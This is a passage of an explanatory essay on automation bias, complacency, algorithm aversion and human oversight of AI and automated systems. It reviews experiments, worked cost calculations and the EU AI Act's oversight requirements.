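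The two sides also mean different things by a failure. Many laboratory experiments simply switch the automation off. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to test predictions about how people respond, and used three aviation events to show the problem with a narrow one. They distinguished three kinds of failure:

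- An isolated part of the automation fails, for example because of a programming error or a loss of power.
- The automation works as designed but produces a bad result because of something connected to it, such as a faulty sensor.
- The automation and its operator work badly together, for example because the system has entered a mode that the operator doesn't know about.

As the National Research Council panel warned, operators notice some failures far more easily than others. The degree of automation could matter a great deal for one kind of failure and hardly at all for another, so more automation may not make all failures harder to handle by the same amount.

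### A study that could decide it

A decisive experiment would use licensed operators in a realistic simulator and randomly assign crews to different degrees of automation. It would compare, at a minimum, a system that analyses information with one that also chooses the action. Each crew would work with its system for months and then face only one failure, without warning. The automation itself would fail for some crews, while a sensor or valve would fail for others. The researchers would measure routine performance and test the crews' knowledge of the plant's current state just before the failure.

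Such an experiment would need far more than eight crews. Suppose that 80% of crews recover properly with the less automated system and only 50% with the more automated one. With one failure per crew, researchers would need about 39 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this large difference at the usual significance level. Testing two kinds of failure separately would double the total to about 156 crews. Few industries could spare that many, which helps to explain why researchers use students or give the same crew several failures.

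### Degrees of automation in AI systems

The four stages also apply to AI tools that people think of as advisers. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that such tools often automate a decision process that their designers meant only to support. A program that presents a finished recommendation has already analysed the case and chosen an answer, even if a person must approve it. Their argument is about how people may become less engaged, and they did not test what happens when the AI fails.

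AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated how concerned they were about intensive-care patients. With AI predictions, nurses did 53% to 67% better than without help when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. For nurses who saw only the AI's annotations on the case, without a prediction, the gains and losses were similar but smaller.

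If annotations count as a lower degree of automation than a prediction, this pattern fits the lumberjack effect. But the researchers were not trying to compare degrees of automation, and a misleading prediction differs from a system that stops working. The nurses may have done worse because they followed wrong advice, even if they could still assess a patient alone as well as ever.

The game-programming experiment in *(Im)Paired Programming* took the AI away. The coding agent automated much more of the work than the chatbot did, so the lumberjack effect predicts that its users would do worse than chatbot users without the AI. Instead, they extended their code better despite understanding it less well, apparently because more of them started from a working version. Automation can therefore reduce people's understanding and still leave them better off when it stops, if it has already done enough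 of the work.

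## Whether people trust automation too much or too little

Experiments on complacency and automation bias mostly count the machine errors that people miss or accept. Some researchers object that these counts can't show that people trust machines too much, because checking takes time and a sensible supervisor won't check everything. Others have found people who trust automation too little, such as pilots who ignore alarms and forecasters who reject a formula that predicts better than they do.

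### The ideal-observer objection

In 2000 Neville Moray, who had run the pasteurisation experiments with John Lee, and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that operators should be called complacent only if they can be shown to have checked less often than an ideal observer would have. A missed failure does not prove this, because even an observer who divided her attention in the way that did the most good overall would miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki also thought the accusation was often unfair. Aerossurance, in *Complacency*, quotes their complaint that such accusations "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real fault may be poor design.

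How often an ideal observer would check depends on what a check costs and what it is likely to save. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *c* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the cost of an uncaught error and *k* the cost of a check. Checking pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

In an invented example, a pharmacist reviews prescriptions prepared by a program. A check catches an error 80% of the time, an uncaught error costs 100, and a check costs 1. If the program is wrong 2% of the time, each check saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 on average, which is more than it costs. If the program is wrong 1% of the time, each check saves only 0.8, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 1.25%. The table shows the total costs for 10,000 prescriptions.

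| Program's error rate | Cost if she checks nothing | Cost if she checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 14,000 |

By this calculation, the pharmacist who never checks makes the right choice with the better program, although she lets through all 100 errors. An investigator who examined any one of those errors would find that she had not checked.

Parasuraman's flight simulation can't resolve this objection because it measured how many failures people caught, not how often they looked. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard by working out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each departure from that strategy. In their model, the best strategy was the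 same whether or not the automation was reliable. That makes sense if the operator must catch every failure and each failure stays visible for only a few seconds, because she then has to keep looking however rare failures are.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but improved over time. They concluded that complacency did not explain these people's poor performance, since complacent people should get worse as they grow used to a machine. The improvement could also have come from practice at the simulation as a whole, which might hide some growing carelessness. Still, the result shows why researchers need a standard for monitoring, since the same people fell short of the ideal while moving towards it.

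### What the calculation leaves out

The pharmacist in the example knows the program's error rate, but real operators seldom do, and even the designers may not. In 1998 the National Research Council advised "extreme caution" about figures such as a reliability of .997. These figures are estimates of an average, and estimates of probabilities so close to 1 tend to be very uncertain. By the formula, a program with a reliability of .997 isn't worth checking, but it would be if the true figure were .98.

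People learn only slowly from experience how much to trust an automated system. A program that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 prescriptions in a row right, and one that is wrong 2% of the time has a 13% chance. A pharmacist who has checked 100 prescriptions and found no errors therefore can't tell which program she has. If she stops checking, she learns nothing more about its error rate. Some checks are worth making because they show how reliable the program is, even when the errors they catch wouldn't justify the effort.

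The formula also adds up harm and effort as if one person bore all of it. Suppose the program is wrong 2% of the time and an uncaught error does 90 units of harm to the patient and 10 to the pharmacist. Each check spares the pharmacist an average of only 0.16 units of harm but takes 1 unit of her time and effort. She has a good reason not to check, although checking would be better overall. The reverse can also happen, when a hospital that fears lawsuits demands checks that take more staff time and effort than the harm they prevent justifies.

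The chance of catching an error also depends on the kind of check. The programmers who asked a coding agent to review its own work did check it, but in a way that was unlikely to expose the defect. When *c* is close to zero, even a check that takes little effort is a waste, and it makes sense to find a better one.

In a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, human factors specialist Gemma Innes-Jones suggested that instead of using the word "complacency", we ask whether the person perceived the risk and whether they were willing to tolerate it. These questions correspond to different parts of the formula. A pharmacist who wrongly thinks the program makes a mistake once in 10,000 prescriptions needs better information, while one who knows the true rate and still doesn't check may need more time, or an employer who makes the patient's loss matter to her.

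The objection is therefore right that a miss alone does not prove complacency, but it does not show that operators usually check enough. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had more than a day to compare the satellite position with Loran-C, which would have taken a few minutes. On any plausible estimate of the effort and the risk, that check was worth making.

### Alarms that are usually false

Operators also ignore machines that they should heed, and alarms are the best-documented example. The 1997 report of the National Research Council describes a warning system that detects 99.9% of dangerous situations and gives a false alarm in 5.94% of safe ones. If only one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, about 98% of the system's alarms will be false.

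Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are then dangerous, and the system sounds an alarm in practically all of them (99.9 on average). The other 99,900 are safe, and 5.94% of them, or about 5,934, also set off the alarm. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

99.9 / (99.9 + 5,934) ≈ 0.0166,

or about 1 in 60. (The Council printed .0168 and 1 in 59, a slight discrepancy with its own inputs.) A pilot who hears this alarm and assumes that nothing is wrong will be right 59 times out of 60.

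Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which the alarm sounds, but the system then misses more dangers. If the same sensor's readings follow bell-shaped curves, as is usually assumed, a threshold that catches 95% of dangers gives a false alarm in about 0.13% of safe situations. About four alarms in ten are then real, but the system misses 50 dangers in every 1,000 instead of one. The Council gives the real example of a DC-9 whose software made its wind shear warning less sensitive while the flaps were moving, to prevent nuisance alarms. In 1994 this kept the warning silent during a severe microburst (a violent downdraught) at Charlotte, North Carolina.

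Removing every false alarm might not be ideal either. In a 1993 analysis of collision warnings for cars, Farber and Paley pointed out that a driver may have only one or two serious rear-end collisions in a lifetime. If the warning never sounded falsely, she would hear it for the first time just before a crash and might not react promptly. They suggested that it should also sound when a collision is possible but the driver would probably avoid it.

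Frequent false alarms do seem to slow people down. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, people kept a marker on a target while watching for an alert, and could win or lose money on both tasks. They responded more slowly to real alerts as the share of alerts that were real fell from 75% to 25%. Even 25% is about 15 times the share in the Council's example.

Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too. Someone who ignores an alarm that is real one time in 60 isn't necessarily trusting it too little. Responding is worthwhile only if ignoring a real alarm is more than 60 times as bad as responding. When the danger is a crash, glancing at another instrument is easily worthwhile, but shutting down an engine may not be. Operators therefore show under-trust most clearly when they don't even look, or when they disconnect the alarm.

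The harm from false alarms may also vary by task. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, gave people a simulated baggage-screening task and an aid that was right 95% of the time. Bartlett found no evidence that the aid's false alarms hurt people's performance more than its misses did, although earlier studies had suggested they would.

People may leave a machine unused for reasons other than distrust. The National Research Council notes that an operator has to spend effort working out whether an aid's solution is better than her own, and may find it easier to do the job by hand. If a study records only whether she switched the aid on, researchers can't tell whether she distrusted it or wanted to avoid that effort.

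### Algorithm aversion

People have some reason to distrust alarms, since most alarms are false. But people also often prefer human judgment when a machine's is plainly better, which is harder to reconcile with the view that they over-trust machines. Reviews going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's in 1954 have found that simple statistical formulas usually predict things like academic success or parole violations more accurately than human experts do.

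*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of why people avoid using algorithms. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done in a business degree. They could see each applicant's test scores, work experience and other details, and the researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. First, one group made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, a second group saw how accurate the model was, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

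Everyone then made ten predictions, earning a dollar for each one that came within five percentiles of the student's true rank. Before starting, they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for all ten. The model predicted better than the participants in every study. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had watched it beat them.

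Dietvorst and colleagues explain this by how people react to errors. A driver who picks a slow route herself shrugs it off, but she may hesitate to use her satnav again if it makes the same mistake. In the studies, people who saw the model and a human forecaster make the same mistake lost confidence in the model faster.

This is good evidence of under-trust, because participants gave up money by betting on the worse forecaster. But the finding is narrower than its name suggests, since people in the control groups, who had not seen the model make mistakes, chose it more often than they chose the human. Later writers have nevertheless cited the paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. The choice was also all or nothing, whereas a doctor or pilot can usually accept a machine's advice in one case and reject it in the next.

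*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies, which found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People may therefore avoid algorithms partly because they dislike giving up all control.

### Algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found what looks like the opposite. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average of 415 earlier guesses and one pound below the true weight. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's guesses.

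The researchers measured how much people used the advice by dividing the change in each person's guess by the distance between the first guess and the advice. The result is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. The average was 0.45 among participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice but only to 149 on other people's.

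Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers asked to guess the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer the human advice.

The participants preferred an algorithm's advice to other people's, but they still gave it too little weight. The average of 415 guesses is a far better guide than one person's first impression, so they should have moved most of the way to 163 pounds. The participant who moved from 143 to 152 was still 12 pounds off, while copying the advice would have left her one pound off.

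### When each occurs

The two sets of experiments differ in ways that help explain their results. Logg's participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes before they used its advice. They also compared the algorithm with other people, whereas most of Dietvorst's participants compared it with themselves. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. People generally give too little weight to other people's advice as well, so some apparent distrust of machines is overconfidence in their own judgment.

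Experience with the task also affects how much people rely on automation. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared lay people with national security professionals who made forecasts as part of their job. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. This fits Lee and Moray's finding that operators take manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the automation.

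How much people rely on AI seems to depend on how much they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the tendency of beginners in any subject to overestimate what they know. But they surveyed each person only once, so their results can't show that someone who learns more about AI will pass through the same stages.

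People also resist algorithms more for some kinds of work than for others. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred not to use them for medical decisions and hesitated to use them for tasks that seemed subjective. However, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data from a well-known study and found that patients preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records. If patients knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred the AI.

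People don't always avoid a machine after seeing it fail. The National Research Council describes a 1994 study by Riley in which neither students nor pilots delayed turning automation back on after it had failed, and some went on relying on it while it was still failing. The Council suggests that people may forgive an occasional failure if the machine is reliable overall. Dietvorst's participants saw the model err again and again, because predictions of a student's success are nearly always wrong by some amount, whereas a pilot may see an autopilot work perfectly for months between faults.

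The two lines of research also concern different decisions. Algorithm aversion is mainly about whether to use a machine, and complacency is about whether to check one already in use. A doctor may resist a new diagnostic program for a year, start using it because the hospital requires it, and stop checking its results a few months later.

### Why a person with a good aid can do worse than the aid

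If people trusted machines the right amount, a person with an aid should do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks, and the results were better for creating content.

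These experiments date from the early 2020s. AI has improved a great deal since then, so it is now more often better than the person supervising it. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone, which suggests that the difficulty remains.

Part of the explanation is that a supervisor improves on a machine's results only if she corrects more errors than she introduces by overruling right answers. In a hypothetical example, an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100. Its supervisor corrects three of its five errors but wrongly overrules four of its right answers. Together they get 94 cases right, one fewer than the aid would have alone.

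A more accurate aid makes it harder for her to improve the results. Suppose the aid improves to 99 right answers in 100, and she corrects and spoils answers at the same rates as before. She now corrects 0.6 errors on average and spoils about 4.2 right answers, so the final score is about 95.4. The aid has improved by four points, but the final score for patients has risen by only 1.4. To avoid doing harm overall, she would have to wrongly overrule fewer than one in 165 of the aid's right answers. As with alarms, when machine errors are rare, even a good detector, human or electronic, will mostly raise false alarms.

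Experiments with simple perceptual tasks show that people are poor at combining a machine's advice with their own judgement. Bartlett had people decide which of two categories a display belonged to, with or without an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid improved their performance, but they still did far worse than they could have by weighting its advice and their own judgement correctly. Telling them how confident the aid was, in words, as a rating or as a ratio of probabilities, didn't help much.

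In a later experiment Bartlett varied the aid's reliability. People came closer to the best possible performance as the aid got worse, but only because the best response to a very poor aid is to ignore it, which is easier than weighting good advice properly. Logg's participants also gave good advice too little weight. They moved less than halfway towards advice that was almost perfect, so they did better than they would have alone but worse than the algorithm.

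In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three standards for human oversight, each harder to meet than the last. The lowest requires a person to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next requires the person to detect the AI's errors and decide whether to override them. The highest, which they call synergy, requires the person to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, so that the two together do better than either would alone. They warn that overseers can also introduce errors and biases, particularly when their means of control are inadequate.

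A supervisor may be worth keeping even when the machine scores higher without her, because she may correct a few disastrous errors while spoiling several answers that hardly matter. If each of the three errors she corrected in the invented example would have done 100 units of harm, and each of the four she introduced does 10, she prevents a net 260 units. Most experiments count every error equally, so their results don't show whether a hospital or an airline should keep its supervisors.

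### How the same person can make both mistakes

A person's trust in a machine can match its average accuracy and still be wrong for nearly every case. If a diagnostic program is right in 98% of routine cases and 58% of unusual ones, and four cases in five are routine, its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who expects 90% accuracy in every case trusts the program too little in routine cases and far too much in unusual ones, so she wastes effort on the routine cases and misses errors in the unusual ones. Telling her the program's overall accuracy wouldn't help, because she already knows it.

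The dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues studied rejected an AI assistant's advice about 36% of the time when only the assistant was right, and gave in to it about 35% of the time when only they were right. They wrongly rejected advice much more often in total, in about 60 decisions against 17, only because the assistant was usually right. A writer could therefore cite the study as evidence that doctors trust AI too much or too little.

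Most other experiments can reveal either too much trust or too little, but not both. Skitka's analysis focused on the 12 events that her automated monitor got wrong, where relying on it could only do harm. Dietvorst and colleagues used a model that predicted more accurately than the participants, who had to choose once for all ten predictions whether to use it, so rejecting it was nearly always a mistake. Both designs are fair, but someone who reads only one kind of study will get a mistaken idea of how people generally behave.

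### What accident reports miss

Accident reports give an even more one-sided picture, because investigations start with harm and work backwards. When an operator accepts a machine's mistake and harm follows, investigators find a faulty output and a person who didn't question it. Nobody investigates when an operator rejects good advice and the result is only, say, an unnecessary scan, a delayed flight or an hour spent redoing work that was already correct.

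Even when rejecting a machine's information ends in disaster, the accident report may not call it distrust. The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to rely on Aegis, which had tracked the Iranian airliner correctly, but people usually attribute the shootdown to stress and confusion in combat.

The labels that investigators use also make it harder to judge how far people trust automation. Aerossurance describes a British study of accidents and near misses involving railway track workers since 2005, in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, applying to 75% of them. In one near miss in 2015, a team had walked back along an open line in the morning without trouble and assumed that they could safely do so again after lunch. They were not relying on an automated system. If the label fits three-quarters of incidents in a job like this, finding it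 in most reports about automation is weak evidence of how far people trust machines.

To find out how often its staff trust a machine too little, an organisation would have to record the advice they reject and check how often it was right. A hospital could do this with a diagnostic program, because the patient's later tests usually reveal the correct diagnosis. It is harder in a cockpit, because a pilot who overrides the autopilot and lands safely rarely learns what the autopilot would have done.

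## What keeps people able to step in

Telling staff to be more careful with a machine they trust too much may achieve little. Skitka's students followed about as many wrong instructions when they had orders to verify every instruction as when they didn't. Researchers have therefore tried giving people back part of the work, changing how they check the machine, and taking them out of decisions they can't make in time.

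### Doing the job by hand now and then

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether a short period of manual work makes people better at monitoring automation. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions on the same kind of flight simulation as in the 1993 experiment, while an automated system monitored the engines.

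In the middle of the second session, the computer gave everyone in one group manual control of the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, it did this only for people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated throughout.

All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that were then given manual control for a while caught significantly more afterward. The National Research Council puts the improvement at about 66% and says it lasted about 20 minutes. With an improvement of that size, a supervisor who had caught 30 out of 100 failures would catch about 50.

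The researchers thought the recovery happened because manual work refreshed people's memory of the engine task. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model made of simple connected units. The model reproduces the original decline in monitoring and the recovery, so a fairly simple process could produce the effect. But the handover may also have reminded people that the engines mattered, and the experiment had no group that received only a reminder.

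If ten minutes of manual work really improves monitoring for only 20 minutes, an operator must do the task by hand a third of the time to keep the improvement. With three automated tasks, she would always be doing one of them by hand. The National Research Council accepted that operators could not take back every task in this way without losing much of the benefit of automation. The experiment doesn't show whether ten minutes of manual work a week would help someone whose machine fails once a year.

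The experiment measured whether people noticed failures, which is only the first part of stepping in. The Council inferred that the same practice should also help people keep their manual skills. People probably need to practise the particular skill that an emergency will require. The airline pilots Casner and colleagues tested often practised flying by hand but were still poor at navigating without the computer.

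### Who decides when to switch

Automation that moves tasks between the machine and the operator as conditions change is called adaptive if the machine controls the switching, and adaptable if the operator does. Adaptive software might estimate an air traffic controller's workload, take over some decisions when the workload gets too high, and hand them back when it falls. With an adaptable system, the controller would switch the help on and off herself.

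The National Research Council describes a study in which Hilburn (1996) tested adaptive automation with experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of the airspace around Amsterdam. In the fixed conditions, controllers either always or never received advice on how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. In the adaptive condition, the advice came on when traffic increased and went off when it decreased. This reduced the controllers' workload, especially in heavy traffic. They also noticed faults in the data link sooner, but this was only a trend.

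Under a schedule like this, controllers do the manual work when traffic is light, so they get little manual practice in heavy traffic, when a failure would be most dangerous.

Adaptive systems can also switch too often. If the software takes over a task whenever the operator's workload passes a limit, the workload drops, the software returns the task, and the workload passes the limit again. Experiments in 1995 found that people can perform worse when control switches at very short intervals, particularly if they have no say in it. The operator also has to keep track of each change. Charles Billings and David Woods warned that an operator who doesn't notice a change may not know which tasks are hers, which is a new kind of mode error.

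Hilburn and colleagues (1993) let one group turn the automation in a flight simulation on and off as they liked. For a second group, the researchers switched it on and off at the same times, as if an intelligent system had chosen them. Both groups benefited from the automation, but the group that had controlled it performed better overall.

This seems to favour leaving the choice to the operator. But the switches came when the first group wanted help, and the second group may have wanted it at other times. A real adaptive system would respond to the person using it, so it may work better than the one in the experiment did.

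Operators also need permission to take over. The Council describes a subway train near Washington, D.C., that hit a standing train because its automatic speed control could not stop it on the snowy track. The driver was alert to the danger of the snowstorm and had asked to run the train by hand. The central controller refused because managers had recently ended, without explanation, a policy that let drivers use manual control from time to time. Kahn and colleagues likewise trace failures of human control to organisations and technical design as well as to users.

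### Holding people accountable

People who expect to justify a decision may examine the evidence more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students in a simulated flight made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Among the professional pilots Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested, only those who already felt accountable did better. The researchers found this link only when they looked back through their data. It may just mean that conscientious pilots tend to both check more and feel more accountable. Pilots are also responsible for their passengers' lives, so having to explain themselves to an experimenter may add little.

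Accountability could even make people defer more. A doctor may find it harder to defend a mistake she made by rejecting a program's advice than one she made by following it. If her hospital asks for an explanation only when she overrules the program, following it is safer for her. A hospital that wants her to check the program's advice would also have to ask her to explain why she accepts it.

### Letting people see the machine fail

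*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared being warned about failures with experiencing them. In it, 24 engineering students supervised the same simulated life-support system that Manzey and colleagues used in their later work. The researchers warned all the students that the automated aid could fail. The system then developed ten faults during training, and the aid announced all ten to half the students but missed two for the other half.

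In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then failed to announce the tenth. About 80% of the students who had only received a warning missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The students who had experienced missed alarms had also looked up more information while everything seemed normal, about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 for the others.

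Three faults later the aid was silent again, and 22% of the first group and 18% of the second missed the fault. The first group had apparently learned about as much from a single failure as the second had from the training. In a real plant the first failure may kill somebody, so it is much better for people to experience their first failure in a simulator.

However, students who had learned that the alarm could stay silent did not become more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. When the aid diagnosed the last fault wrongly, 74% of all students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

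Trainers may therefore have to demonstrate each important kind of failure. They can do this for an alarm system with two functions, but it is much harder for an AI assistant that can misread a question, invent a source or leave out an exception.

The groups were also small. The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to about eight of ten students in one group and two of eleven in the other. The test was on the same day as the training. But the students stayed cautious through nine correct alarms in a row, much longer than Dissanayake's programmers did.

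These results partly conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Telling people about the problem has repeatedly done little, consistent with that conclusion. But experiencing failures can reduce some errors, although it clearly doesn't prevent all of them.

### Judging before seeing the advice

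People who see a machine's answer first may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to require them to record their own answer before they see the machine's. This also keeps them practising their judgement, which a warning or a demand for accountability doesn't ensure.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar measures with 199 people. Participants had to change an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

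People who faced these obstacles were less likely to follow wrong suggestions than people who saw the explanation at once. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others, so the users who most need help may benefit least.

Studies with newer AI assistants suggest that having people judge a case before they see the advice is not enough. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians all answered first but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the assistant was wrong. Since nobody saw the advice first, the study can't show how much answering first helped. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped doctors whether they saw its suggestions before or after making their own judgment.

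Another approach is to show people which answers they should doubt most, as the traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested did. This takes less of the doctor's time than a second full judgement.

Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer takes longer and can make people hold on to their own mistakes. Suppose a doctor is right in 85 cases out of 100 and her program is right in 95. If writing down her answer makes her more attached to it, she will resist some of the program's five errors, but she will also keep some of her own fifteen. Logg's participants gave too little weight to good advice after making their own guess, so this is a risk when the machine is more accurate than the person.

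### Taking people out of the fastest decisions

None of these remedies helps if the operator has no time to respond. The nuclear industry therefore automates every safety action needed within ten minutes of a major event. According to the National Research Council, this practice grew out of an early agreement among reactor engineers that certain actions after a loss of coolant had to be fully automatic.

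The practice applies the panel's comparison between the time available and the recovery response time. Engineers assume that no crew, however quick, can be relied on in the first ten minutes. Operators can use that time to work out what has happened. They also have less opportunity to make things worse, as the operators at Three Mile Island did in 1979 when they cut back emergency cooling water that had started automatically.

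The right limit depends on the job. A ten-minute limit would make no sense for a car, but by the same reasoning, Uber would have left emergency braking on in its test car at Tempe.

Preventing people from stepping in is dangerous when designers have not foreseen the situation. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw, and the pilot could not use the thrust reversers and brakes because the landing-gear sensors had not registered the aircraft's weight. The designers had meant this restriction to stop pilots from deploying the devices in the air by mistake. The National Research Council calls the accident the designer's error, because the designer had trusted the sensor more than the pilot.

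A system can restrict operators' ability to intervene without locking them out completely. The Council mentions requiring a second confirmation, covering a switch with a guard, testing the operator's capability before allowing an override, and requiring two people to act independently, as officers do before firing a ballistic missile. These safeguards make mistaken interventions less likely but also delay correct ones, so they suit actions that are hard to reverse and can wait a little.

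### When human control is worth keeping

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) extended this reasoning from speed to accuracy in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*. They used "control problem" to mean the tendency of people who supervise a reliable system to become complacent, rely on it too much or lose the confidence to overrule it. They argued that, except in special circumstances, organisations should use algorithms for high-stakes decisions only if the algorithms are significantly better than people at that kind of decision.

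Better systems make people more complacent, but complacency does less harm when the machine is better than the person. Suppose a clerk working by hand decides 95 insurance claims in 100 correctly. If she stops checking a program that gets 90 right, the office makes more mistakes than it did without the program, but if the program gets 99 right, the office makes fewer. A system is dangerous when it is accurate enough that people stop checking it but not accurate enough to run unchecked.

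Zerilli and colleagues thought the most promising strategy was to divide the work so that the person and the machine each make the decisions they handle better. Suppose the program gets 99.5% of routine claims right but only 80% of unusual ones, and four claims in five are routine. The program alone would get 95.6% right. If it decides the routine claims and the clerk decides the unusual ones at her usual 95%, the office gets 98.6% right. The clerk also stays in the loop for her share of the work, because she makes whole decisions instead of watching a machine make them.

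The calculation assumes that somebody can tell which claims are unusual and that the clerk stays as good as she was. Bainbridge's argument gives a reason to doubt the second assumption, because the clerk learned to recognise unusual claims partly by handling ordinary ones. An office that divides the work permanently may have to send her some routine claims to keep her in practice.

The test that Zerilli and colleagues propose would justify less human control now than in 2019, because AI is now better than people at more tasks. But the test concerns the quality of decisions, and laws that require human oversight often have other purposes too, such as making sure that somebody can answer for a decision.

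### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The Act classes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control as high-risk. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

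The overseers must be able to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

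Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to give its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

The Act as adopted applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems listed by their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore applies to recruitment software only if the original dates stand, and doesn't yet apply to medical devices under either timetable. The Act's bans on certain uses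 of AI have applied since February 2025, and its first duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

The EU AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, automation bias, but making people aware of it is one of the weaker remedies. When Skitka taught students about the bias, they made fewer commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but no fewer omission errors (missing problems the system didn't flag). Students working in pairs did no better than those working alone. The Act's rule for remote biometric identification may work better because it requires two people to check each match separately, whereas Skitka's pairs worked together.

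The parts about authority and the ability to stop the system are better supported. The Washington train driver knew about the danger and had the means to run the train by hand, but not the authority. However, Article 14 does not say how many errors an overseer must catch. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which an organisation can establish only by measuring results.

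### Overseers who take the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who approves its decisions.

Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. To meet this standard, a welfare office would have to test whether its caseworkers catch the program's mistakes under their real workload, not just add an approval button.

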